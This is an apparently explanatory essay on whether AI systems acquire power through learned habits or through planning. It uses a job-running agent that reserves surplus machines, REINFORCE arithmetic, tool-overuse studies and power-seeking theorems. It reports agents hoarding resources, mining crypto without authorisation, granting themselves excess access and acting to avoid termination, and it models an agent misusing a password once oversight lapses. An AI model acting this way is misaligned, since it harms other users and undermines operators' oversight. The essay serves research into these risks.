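# Power acquisition by AI through learned habits, without power as a goal

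## Habits, plans and power: the question and three example agents

In AI safety research, power-seeking is the tendency of an AI system to gain and keep control over things that are useful for many purposes, such as money, computers, access rights and influence over people. Researchers worry that people may find it hard to correct or switch off a system with a great deal of this control. The usual explanation is that a system pursues power as a means to its objective, because power helps with nearly any objective. But a system could also acquire power through habit. Training may have rewarded actions that bring machines, money or access until the system takes them routinely, with nothing inside it that represents power or plans to get it. People disagree about whether such a system is power-seeking, partly because they disagree about what the term means and partly because they disagree about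 what training does.

Suppose an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps instead of answering a single question) runs computing jobs for a company. For each job in its queue, the agent reserves machines from a pool that several teams share, runs the job and returns the results. After a few months, its operators notice that it nearly always reserves more machines than the job needs. Nobody told it to do this, and the extra machines sit idle while other teams wait. The operators have complete logs of what the agent reserved and when, but the logs are consistent with several quite different explanations of why it reserved so many.

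### Power, policies, habits and plans

Power here means control over things useful for many ends. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly defines it as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Spare machines provide a modest amount of power, since a payroll team and an intruder sending spam could both use them. The definition doesn't depend on the holder's motives, so a person who inherits a fortune has power even if they never sought it.

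The standard argument about AI and power starts from the claim that power is useful for many goals, but it needs separate support for the claim that agents will pursue power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal under most ways of assigning reward. Their theorem concerns the best possible behaviour for a given reward, which may differ from what a network actually learns in training. The job-running agent plainly obtains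 useful things, but it is unclear whether it pursues them.

An agent like this is typically a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turn an input into an output. The trained network stores a policy, the rule that determines what the agent does given what it observes. Usually the policy gives each available action a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. During training, a program gives the agent's actions a score, called the reward. Reinforcement is the training step that adjusts the parameters to make actions followed by high reward more probable in similar situations. The trained agent may contain no description of the reward.

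A habit, or heuristic, is a learned tendency to respond to a kind of situation with a kind of action, without predicting the consequences. Planning means predicting the consequences of several actions, comparing them, and choosing one. Carlsmith illustrates the contrast with a hand that jerks back from a hot stove and a person who works out how to travel from New York to San Francisco. He warns that the distinction quickly becomes unclear. All complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps, so finding such steps inside a system does not rule out that the system as a whole is planning.

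### Three agents with the same training record

Picture three versions of the job-running agent, which all went through training on the same jobs with the same reward.

The habit agent reserves extra machines whenever a familiar kind of job starts, such as a large simulation from the engineering queue. It links the job's appearance to the action and doesn't track what the machines make possible. If the company moved to a system where the same command reserved meeting rooms, and the jobs looked the same, the agent would keep issuing the command and book up the meeting rooms.

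The drive agent has a learned internal signal for control over resources, and it favours available actions that raise that signal. Gaining machines, storage, a bigger budget or an administrator's password all raise it. If the agent is offered wider permissions during a job that does not need them, it takes them anyway. It does not look ahead to how it could use what it gains.

The planning agent takes extra machines because it predicts that they will be useful. It uses a model of the cluster to estimate how likely the job is to finish with and without them, and picks the better option. If it learns that extra machines cannot help with a certain job, it no longer has a reason to reserve them, unless it foresees another use for them.

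The three agents leave identical logs on the training jobs. They also get the same reward, because it depends on whether the job finished, regardless of which computation led to the reservation. Their differences appear only in unfamiliar circumstances or in the network's internals, and testing for them there has its own difficulties.

### How reinforcement builds the habit

The drive agent and the planning agent need internal machinery that training may or may not produce. The habit agent needs very little of it, as a small calculation shows.

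The basic training rule here is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises expected reward. In symbols:

θ ← θ + η · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters, s is the situation, a is the action the system took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action in that situation. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more probable. G is the return, the total reward that followed the action, often with later rewards counting for less. The baseline b is a reference level, such as the average return, and subtracting it reduces noise in the updates without changing their average. The step size η scales each update. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the rule without a baseline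 and explains that it makes a course of action more likely if the rewards add up to a positive number, and less likely otherwise.

A simplified version of the job-running agent has a policy with only one parameter. At the start of each job, the agent reserves extra machines with probability p, and the parameter θ is the log-odds of reserving, ln(p / (1 − p)). Initially p = 0.1, so the agent reserves extra machines on one job in ten, more or less by accident. Jobs succeed 90% of the time with extra machines and 70% of the time without. A success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the baseline is zero.

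For a policy this simple the factor ∇ log π equals 1 − p when the agent reserved machines and −p when it did not. A job can go four ways:

| What happens | How often | Push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves extra machines, job succeeds | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | +0.9 |
| Reserves extra machines, job fails | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |
| Reserves none, job succeeds | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.1 |
| Reserves none, job fails | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0 |

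Most successes come without extra machines, and each of these pushes slightly against reserving them. The rarer successes with extra machines push harder toward reserving them. The average push toward reserving is 0.09 × 0.9 − 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.018. In general, it is p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.7), or p(1 − p) × 0.2.

With a step size of 1, and each update equal to this average push, p reaches 0.5 after about 66 updates and 0.9 after about 133. (A run that updated after every job would scatter widely around this path.) The climb starts slowly because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the agent rarely tries the action. About half of the first 66 updates go into getting from 0.1 to 0.2. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) contains a similar derivation for a toy policy with several actions, in which likely actions receive large updates and unlikely ones receive small ones. If the job-running agent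 had started at p = 0.01, it would have needed about 540 updates to reach 0.5. If it had started at 0, p would never have increased, because reinforcement can only strengthen what a system already does now and then.

The calculation uses only the current probability, two success rates and a step size. It has no term for how many machines the agent holds or what else they could do. If the action were something trivial, such as writing the log file in capital letters, and some quirk of the software made it raise the success rate from 70% to 90%, the curve would be the same. When the agent goes from taking extra resources on a tenth of its jobs to taking them on nine tenths, the only change in the agent is that one number rises from about −2.2 to 2.2.

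A real network has billions of parameters, and the same rule adjusts all those that contributed to the action. If the network already does something like planning, and that planning led to the reservation, reinforcement can strengthen the planning too. So although the example shows that reinforcement is enough to produce resource-taking without any representation of power, a given large model may have learned its resource-taking another way.

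### Jobs where the extra machines do not help

Suppose the company now sends the agent jobs that look the same to it as the earlier ones but succeed 90% of the time with or without extra machines. If training has ended, the agent's parameters no longer change, so it keeps reserving extra machines for nine jobs in ten.

If training continues, the average push is p(1 − p) × 0, which is zero. At p = 0.9, the agent reserves machines and succeeds on 81% of jobs, each of which adds 0.1 to the log-odds. It succeeds without reserving them on 9% of jobs, each of which subtracts 0.9. The average contributions are +0.081 and −0.081, so they cancel. Chance may move p up or down in a particular run, but nothing in the rule makes the agent stop reserving machines. Training measures finished jobs, so reserving machines for no benefit is not a mistake by that measure.

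The same holds for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a task contributes zero gradient when every attempt earns the same reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a defect, since the model then learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. It also means that training does not correct a wasteful habit once the jobs are easy enough that every attempt succeeds, because less wasteful attempts earn no extra reward.

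Some training set-ups add a term that penalises distance from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. On the new jobs, that term would slowly pull p back toward 0.1. It pulls toward the earlier behaviour, whatever that was, so a model that had reserved surplus machines from the beginning would keep doing so.

Language models show a comparable pattern with tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. In one run, they put a meaningless tag, styled like an entry in a web index, before every factual question. They then tested the model on grade-school mathematics problems with the tag in front. The model called the search tool on 40.1% of the tagged problems and on 0.9% of the same problems without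 the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so the useless searches would barely have changed a reward based on correct answers. When the researchers also subtracted 0.5 points from the reward for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, the search rate on tagged problems was 0.2%.

Two further results complicate the comparison with the one-number agent. First, putting tags styled like program code on the mathematics problems produced no clear habit of calling Python on factual questions. The model had made little progress on the mathematics during training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts form only for a tool the model has learned to use well. This is at least consistent with the rule, which strengthens an action only where it is rewarded. Second, putting the code-styled tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most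 3.5 percentage points. A tag that already suggested searching had a much larger effect, so the habit drew on associations the model had before this training began. A search call is also a very small acquisition, and the model keeps nothing after it ends. So although the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement can tie a tool to an irrelevant cue, it is only weak evidence about power.

A penalty on the action reverses the drift. If the job-running agent loses 0.05 of reward per reservation on the jobs where extra machines are useless, the average push becomes −0.05 × p(1 − p), which brings p from 0.9 back to 0.5 in about 266 updates. The same penalty on the original jobs would only have slowed the habit's growth, since an advantage of 0.15 remains. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty of this size to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. They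 first trained it to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded only correct answers. It went from using the tool for 2.2 rounds per problem to 6.8, above their estimate of the most that correct solutions required. In further training with a penalty of 0.05 per call, the average fell from 6.83 rounds to 2.77, and accuracy across three benchmarks dropped by only about one point.

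Zeng and colleagues also explain why AI systems overuse a tool when the reward does not penalize calls to it. The best policy is then to make a call whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer, even by one in ten thousand. A system that calculated perfectly under such a reward would also make more calls than its designers wanted. Overuse is not always a habit, so we cannot tell from a rising count of tool calls alone which kind of agent produced it.

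People who build resource managers face this problem directly. Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026) used a policy-gradient method in *VERA* to train an agent that sets how much memory jobs may hold on a cluster run by Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. Every two seconds, the agent can raise or lower a job's limit by up to 10%. Its reward is highest when the job uses about 87% of its limit. The reward falls gently below that level, to penalize waste, and ten times as steeply above it. Running out of memory brings a further penalty and ends the episode. In live tests, the agent gave back 31.6% of the spare memory.

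If the penalty for waste were removed and the penalty for running out kept, the same method would tend to favour large allowances. Pramono and colleagues compared their agent with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which learns no policy and recommends the 90th percentile of past memory use plus 15%. On the same runs, its recommendations raised the limits by an average of 7.9% of the spare memory. Few people would attribute this increase to a motive, since it comes from a simple formula.

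The habit agent falls between that formula and a schemer, and researchers disagree about where the term "power-seeking" starts to apply. On one view, any system that reliably acts to increase its control over useful things is power-seeking, whatever mechanism produces the actions. Carlsmith reserves the term for active efforts to gain or keep power that arise from a system's objectives, which fits the planning agent better than the habit agent. Shard theory describes a trained network as a collection of learned influences that particular contexts activate. Under shard theory, reinforcement could lead a network to value power for its own sake, much as the drive agent does. On another view, a system's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour. The habit agent would then seek power only if "it seeks power" predicted its behaviour better than "it reserves machines when a certain kind of job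 begins".

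## The view that behaviour alone makes a system power-seeking

On this view, a system is power-seeking if it regularly acts in ways that gain or keep control over useful things beyond what its task requires, whatever goes on inside it. The main reason to define power-seeking by conduct is that the other teams in the company wait just as long whichever of the three agents holds the machines. We already treat pollution this way. A factory that empties waste into a river pollutes it, whether or not the owners meant to.

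The operators can also read the agent's logs, but they have to infer its motives, and that inference is especially unreliable for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the term "power-seeking" depended on motive, operators might be unable to apply it to any system for a long time.

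People already record AI incidents without identifying a motive. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in a public incident monitor, describes an agent that diverted its developers' processors during training. The entry has fields for the type of harm, the industry and the affected parties, but none for why the agent did it. Such records show that people can classify conduct usefully without settling the motive, but because they sort events by harm, they don't show that "power-seeking" is the right name for the conduct.

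Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, use a definition of this kind, counting an AI system as power-seeking if it attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its tasks require. They gave seven language models routine administration tasks on a Linux computer and looked for actions beyond the minimum needed. For example, a model asked to create a user account that can only read log files exceeds that minimum if it also gives itself unrestricted access to the machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, judged all the models and flagged excess actions whether or not the tested model had written down any intent. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of the 51. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6% per model. The models tested are older than the best now available.

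*Cortex* (2026) contains nearly the opposite kind of power-seeking test, which gives the top score to answers that clearly express a willingness or intent to gain or use power. A chatbot could get that score without ever having gained any power, while the job-running agent could not take the test because it doesn't answer questions.

### Deception without intent

Deception normally implies a motive, but researchers have already tried defining it for AI systems without one. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system literally has beliefs or goals. They argue that what matters for reducing risk is whether the system regularly behaves in ways that we would call deceptive in a person. Their examples include Pluribus, a poker program that bluffs people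 into folding, and chatbots that agree with users regardless of the facts.

A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), takes a similar definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. This definition doesn't require intention, but it still involves mental states, since the formal version compares the receiver's belief with the sender's.

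Other researchers want to keep motive in the definition of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a deceiver must privately hold an accurate picture of the facts while conveying a false one, and experimenters should be careful about using the word "deception" until they have shown both.

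In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates the problem with two coin tosses. One decides whether a system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and does not admit it. This looks like deception, but the system does not withhold the admission because of its effect on the user. Weighting the coins would make the pattern more frequent but not more intentional. Shkolnikov accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse for identifying mechanisms.

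The habit agent is much like a weighted coin, since one number sets how often it reserves extra machines. But in Shkolnikov's example a person chose the weights, whereas training raised the habit agent's number because reservations were followed by finished jobs. So the habit grew strong because extra machines help finish jobs, not because they give the agent control.

The objection is also weaker for power-seeking than for deception. Deceiving someone plausibly requires some grasp of the truth, but a system can hold fifty machines without any grasp of what they are for. If the definition implies a motive, it does so through the word "seeking". *danger of suggestive terminology* lists "power-seeking" among terms whose connotations can distort how people think about AI. A defender of the behavioural view could say "power-acquiring" instead and keep every argument so far, which suggests that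 part of the dispute is about the word.

### A theorem about choosers that do not plan

A mathematical argument also supports separating power-seeking from planning. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the 2021 theorem on optimal policies to many ways of choosing that are far from optimal. They count a policy as power-seeking if its actions lead to states from which an ideal planner could do well on average across a wide range of reward functions. The ideal planner is used only to measure power, so the policy itself need not plan.

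The main concept is retargetability. A decision-making procedure usually depends on a setting that people can change, such as the values it assigns to outcomes or the reward used to train it. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes it favour the first set, some rearrangement of the values in that setting makes it favour the second.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so that there are six possible arrangements. A player who picks the most valuable outcome dies only if the ghost has the 10, which is true of two arrangements out of six. Other players can be compared in the same way:

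| How the player picks an outcome | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random, with odds that rise steeply with value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring the values | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Even a player who seeks the outcome with the lowest value usually survives, because being caught by the ghost has the lowest value in only two of the six arrangements. The result follows from survival leading to two outcomes and death to one.

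The general theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. Here A is death and B is the two fruits. Write p(B | θ) for the probability of ending in B under the setting θ. Suppose that for every setting that favours A, there are n rearrangements that favour B. Suppose also that all of these are permitted settings, and that no two of them coincide, even when they start from different settings. Then, among all the rearrangements θ′ of any setting,

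number with p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′) ≥ n × number with p(A | θ′) > p(B | θ′)

The proof matches each setting that favours A with n settings that favour B. No two settings that favour A share a match, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with the apple's or the cherry's.

The theorem doesn't require the chooser to plan, choose well or represent power. But it does require that rearranging the setting change the choice in the right way, so it excludes a player who always picks the ghost. "Tend" refers to a majority of settings, not to what one agent does over time.

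To apply this to trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat the training process as the chooser and the reward as its setting. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. The habit agent can therefore be inflexible once training ends and still be the product of a retargetable process. The process has to discover the relevant actions, however. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never got out of the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward beyond that room could affect what it learned. Likewise, the reward for reserving machines could not affect what the one-number agent learned when its chance of reserving them started at zero. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable because they explore more.

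### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad argues that theorems of this type don't support the fear that AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The latest version of his paper concentrates on the 2021 theorem, which shows the much weaker claim that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are optimal under most arrangements of reward. He expects many of his points to carry over to its successors. An earlier version, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, made this complaint about the 2022 paper by name.

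He also objects to the counting itself. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One rearrangement swaps these values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options makes most rearrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. To get from a count of rearrangements to a probability, we would need to know how training selects among them, which the theorem doesn't model.

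Turner has come to a similar conclusion, describing both power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). The post gives the example of a network that learned addition from 992 problems with four-digit numbers. Such networks generalise to new sums, even though nearly all the functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to most others. If we only counted functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums.

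Another of Thorstad's objections uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem's logic most reward functions would send the agent there for good. Either this is right, and designers have an easy way to keep the agent harmless, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, and the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour to begin with. The theorem's notion of power also differs from the ordinary one, since an agent in Dreamland has many options but controls nothing that anyone else could use.

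Given these criticisms, the theorem provides little reason to expect that a particular training run will produce an agent that hoards machines. It still shows that policies can end up in powerful positions without choosing by prediction and comparison. The criticisms also leave the definition intact, because Thorstad disputes what future agents will do, and the operators in our example have an agent that is already hoarding.

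### Lottery winners, popular products and viruses

A more direct objection to the behavioural view is that it may include too much. A lottery winner gains control over something useful. So does a word processor, in a sense, if offices depend on it so heavily that they cannot switch. A flu virus takes over the machinery of one cell after another and uses it to copy itself. It would be odd to call the first two power-seeking, and the term fits the virus only loosely at best.

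The *SysAdmin* results include a real case of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of any model, partly because it could see a list of upcoming tasks and took this as permission to start on them. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination rather than strategy, and say that separating the two would have lowered the rate. Claude Opus 4.6's results raise a different difficulty. In some runs, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. At 69%, it went back to repair earlier failures and wrote that it was trying to get above 70%. The researchers count this as self-preservation, but the repairs look like a bid for survival only because of what the model wrote. So although the definition mentions only conduct (apart from the word "attempts"), the researchers consulted the model's reasons when the conduct was ambiguous.

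A natural reply is to require that the acquisition be systematic across situations. This excludes the lottery winner, who won once by a method that loses money on average. It probably also excludes the word processor, because its customers spread it. The virus still qualifies, and a defender might accept that, since doctors fight viruses without considering motives. Alternatively, a defender might narrow the definition further, for instance by counting only effects that explain why selection preserved the behaviour.

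But "systematic" can mean two things. It may mean only that the system does the same thing whenever a certain kind of situation comes up. The habit agent is systematic in this sense, but so is a heavily weighted coin. Or it may mean that the system keeps gaining control when circumstances change, by switching to a different action if the usual one stops working, which is much closer to having a goal.

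Functional definitions tend to shift toward the second meaning. Park and colleagues speak of false beliefs "as a means to" another outcome, and explain that the falsehoods promote some outcome involved in the system's training or functioning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to acquire resources that help achieve goals, though it does not require an AI to want power in a human sense.

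*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the company starts giving every job the extra machines automatically, the agent can see this, and a further request would add nothing. The planning agent stops asking because it already has what it predicted would help. The drive agent has no reason to ask either, since the request no longer raises its signal. The habit agent keeps asking. The test therefore uses only behaviour to distinguish the habit agent from the two agents whose actions depend on what they gain.

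If "systematic" has this stronger meaning, the habit agent is not power-seeking, and the behavioural definition now includes something like a goal. The argument from losses supports the weaker meaning, because the other teams are no better off when the hoarding is inflexible. On the weaker meaning, all three agents are power-seeking if they routinely take more machines than their jobs require, and a definition based on their identical training logs cannot distinguish between them.

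The three agents behave differently on other jobs, so they also get different verdicts. The drive agent counts as power-seeking in the widest range of situations, because it also takes passwords, budgets and permissions that its work doesn't require. The habit agent counts as power-seeking wherever the familiar kind of job appears, including jobs where extra machines are useless. The planning agent can learn to leave the machines alone on those jobs. Judged by its behaviour there, it is the least power-seeking of the three, although it is also the best able to find a new way of getting machines when it needs them.

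## The view that power-seeking requires a motive and a plan

Some researchers would reverse that last verdict. They think that of the three agents, only the planning agent seeks power, because it takes machines to achieve a goal. The habit agent may end up with just as many machines, but it doesn't take them for any purpose of its own.

Carlsmith prefers this narrower sense because an agent that seeks power would work against people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread and won't change tactics when a clean-up crew arrives. He grants that viruses are a closer analogy, but they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence, so the flu virus, a problem for the behavioural definition, is not a problem for this one. He also expects other AI failures to be easier to contain, since a system that isn't trying to gain power can do only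 as much harm as its existing power allows and won't fight to keep that power. The habit agent fits only half of this description, because it won't fight to keep its machines but does gain more of them than it started with.

### What an agent needs in order to seek power

Carlsmith's report concentrates on AI systems that combine great skill at important tasks with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from more power. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its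 model covers only the board. A thermostat has neither capacity, and a language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning in this sense unless it chooses its words for their effects.

Carlsmith requires only that a system work in a way similar enough to planning that the same predictions hold. The network doesn't need to contain an explicit objective or a recognisable planning algorithm. His view is therefore close to theories that define goals by prediction.

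He calls power-seeking misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it arises from problems with the system's objectives. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

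In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out the requirements in more detail, grouping them into agency, motivation and incentives. To meet the agency conditions, a system must be able to plan, it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the options it considers must include seeking power. A plan must also drive the behaviour in question. A system that can plan may still act without planning, as people often do. A large language model could pass every test of planning ability and still reserve machines out of habit.

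The motivation conditions are that the system cares about some outcome in the world, and cares about it over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, even if they would help.

The incentive condition is that seeking power must be the better choice overall, given what the system cares about. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with about an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she has to spend it on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

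The same reasoning applies to the job-running agent. Suppose the planning agent comes across an administrator's password that would let it finish 10 more jobs this month. If the operators catch it, they will restrict its access, and it will finish 30 fewer. If q is its chance of escaping notice, the expected gain from using the password is

10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30

which is positive only when q is above 0.75. An agent that cares only about finished jobs therefore leaves the password alone while the operators are watching closely, and uses it once they stop. If it also minds using other people's passwords, as much as it would mind losing five jobs, the threshold rises to 0.875. The drive agent takes the password whatever the odds, since it doesn't look ahead to the operators' response. The habit agent ignores it, because passwords have no part in its routine.

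Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already plan, follow through and care about outcomes, at least weakly. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider seeking power or care about a distant enough future. He thinks it is much less clear that the incentive condition will hold by default, even for superintelligent agents. In an earlier report, he raised the possibility that training will give planners habits of thought that steer them away from power.

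### Goals large enough to need power

Thorstad distinguishes between what is useful to agents and what they pursue. The standard argument lacks a step from the first to the second, and the planning view supplies one with a claim about the scale of an agent's goals. Money and computers are useful for many goals, but their usefulness gives an agent a reason to pursue them only if its own goals are large enough to benefit. The agent must also recognise that reason and act on it.

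In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) develop a version of this argument for neural networks. They argue that a network could plan towards a goal without a separate planning module if it has learned to represent outcomes and predictions in its parameters. They call a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations.

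The scope of an agent's goal determines how long power remains useful to it. A robot fetching coffee needs to keep running only until it delivers the coffee. An agent that wanted a company to grow for the next thirty years would have reasons to keep running, gather money and win allies throughout that time.

The planning agent is closer to the coffee robot. Its goal is to finish one job, after which it has no use for the machines, so it seeks power only briefly and on a small scale. If its goal covered all the company's jobs for years to come, the same ability to plan would give it reasons to hold on to machines between jobs and oppose cuts to its budget.

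Ngo and colleagues expect broadly scoped goals to arise mainly when networks generalise beyond their fine-tuning tasks. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. This is reasonable evidence that a learned aim can extend to new situations, but much weaker evidence that an aim learned on short tasks would extend to a plan lasting decades.

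### Acting for a reason

The planning view also has to explain how taking machines differs from taking them for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still widely accept that people typically perform intentional actions for reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* contrasts habit with planning in a way that helps apply this idea to AI systems. A system under habitual control stores only how valuable each action is in each situation, while a system under goal-directed control separately represents what each action leads to and how valuable that outcome is.

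Dung discusses a view on which goal-directed control is enough for acting for reasons. A stricter tradition also requires that the agent can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, and nothing in the description of the planning agent suggests that it can. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) comes close to the less demanding view, because it holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the consequences of its possible actions.

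*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed the test of intention that separated the habit agent from the other two. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. The test also distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, even if he knows that he will.

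In the formal version, π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, U is what the agent values and Y is an outcome. The central condition is that, for some alternative π′,

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′, with Y held as it would be under π

Ward and colleagues also require that Y include nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects, and that Y be held fixed only in the circumstances where doing so matters. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect.

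Take the planning agent, which values a finished job at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. Reserving extra machines gives it an expected value of 0.9, and not reserving them gives 0.7. If the job had the extra machines regardless, not reserving them would also give 0.9. The condition holds, so the agent intends to have the machines. If the other teams had to wait regardless, not reserving machines would still give only 0.7, so the agent does not intend the delay it causes them. (Lawyers sometimes count near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, but this definition does not.)

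People often can't read an AI system's beliefs or values, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which an observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent behaves differently. The table shows the results for the three agents, assuming that making a request has a slight downside, so an agent with nothing to gain doesn't make one.

| What will happen regardless | Habit agent | Drive agent | Planning agent |
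|---|---|---|---|
| The job gets the extra machines | Still asks | Stops asking | Stops asking |
| The job finishes | Still asks | Still asks | Stops asking |
| The other teams wait | Still asks | Still asks | Still asks |

The habit agent intends none of these outcomes. It would keep asking no matter what else the company guaranteed, as long as the jobs looked the same to it. The planning agent intends the finished job as an end and the machines as a means. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that intends every step necessary to get the coffee, including resisting attempts to switch it off.

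The drive agent intends to have control but has no plan for it. A version of the planning view based on intention alone would therefore count the drive agent as power-seeking too. Carlsmith's conditions exclude it because it neither plans nor wants the machines for any further purpose. He considers it a real possibility that AI systems will come to value power for its own sake, but he leaves such cases aside. They would need a different argument, about which values training produces rather than what is useful for most goals.

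The test can mislead in practice because a system that fails it for one outcome may pass it for another. Ward and colleagues apply it to an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the levels the agent learned on, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent instead, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. It may well have intended to reach the end.

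A different problem came up with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive, may have changed what the model recognised in the request or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. If so, the refusal would not show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, as a naive reading of the test implies. The habit agent could produce a similar false result. If the company announced its free machines in a banner on the job page, the job might no longer look familiar to the agent. It would then stop asking, and the test would wrongly suggest that it had wanted the machines all along.

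### How a planner responds to obstacles

Suppose the operators limit every job to 20 machines. The habit agent keeps requesting 40 and receives 20. If a job really needs 40, the planning agent may notice that the limit applies to each job separately and split the work into two jobs. The drive agent would accept storage or permissions if offered, but it wouldn't split the job, because splitting it brings no control until later.

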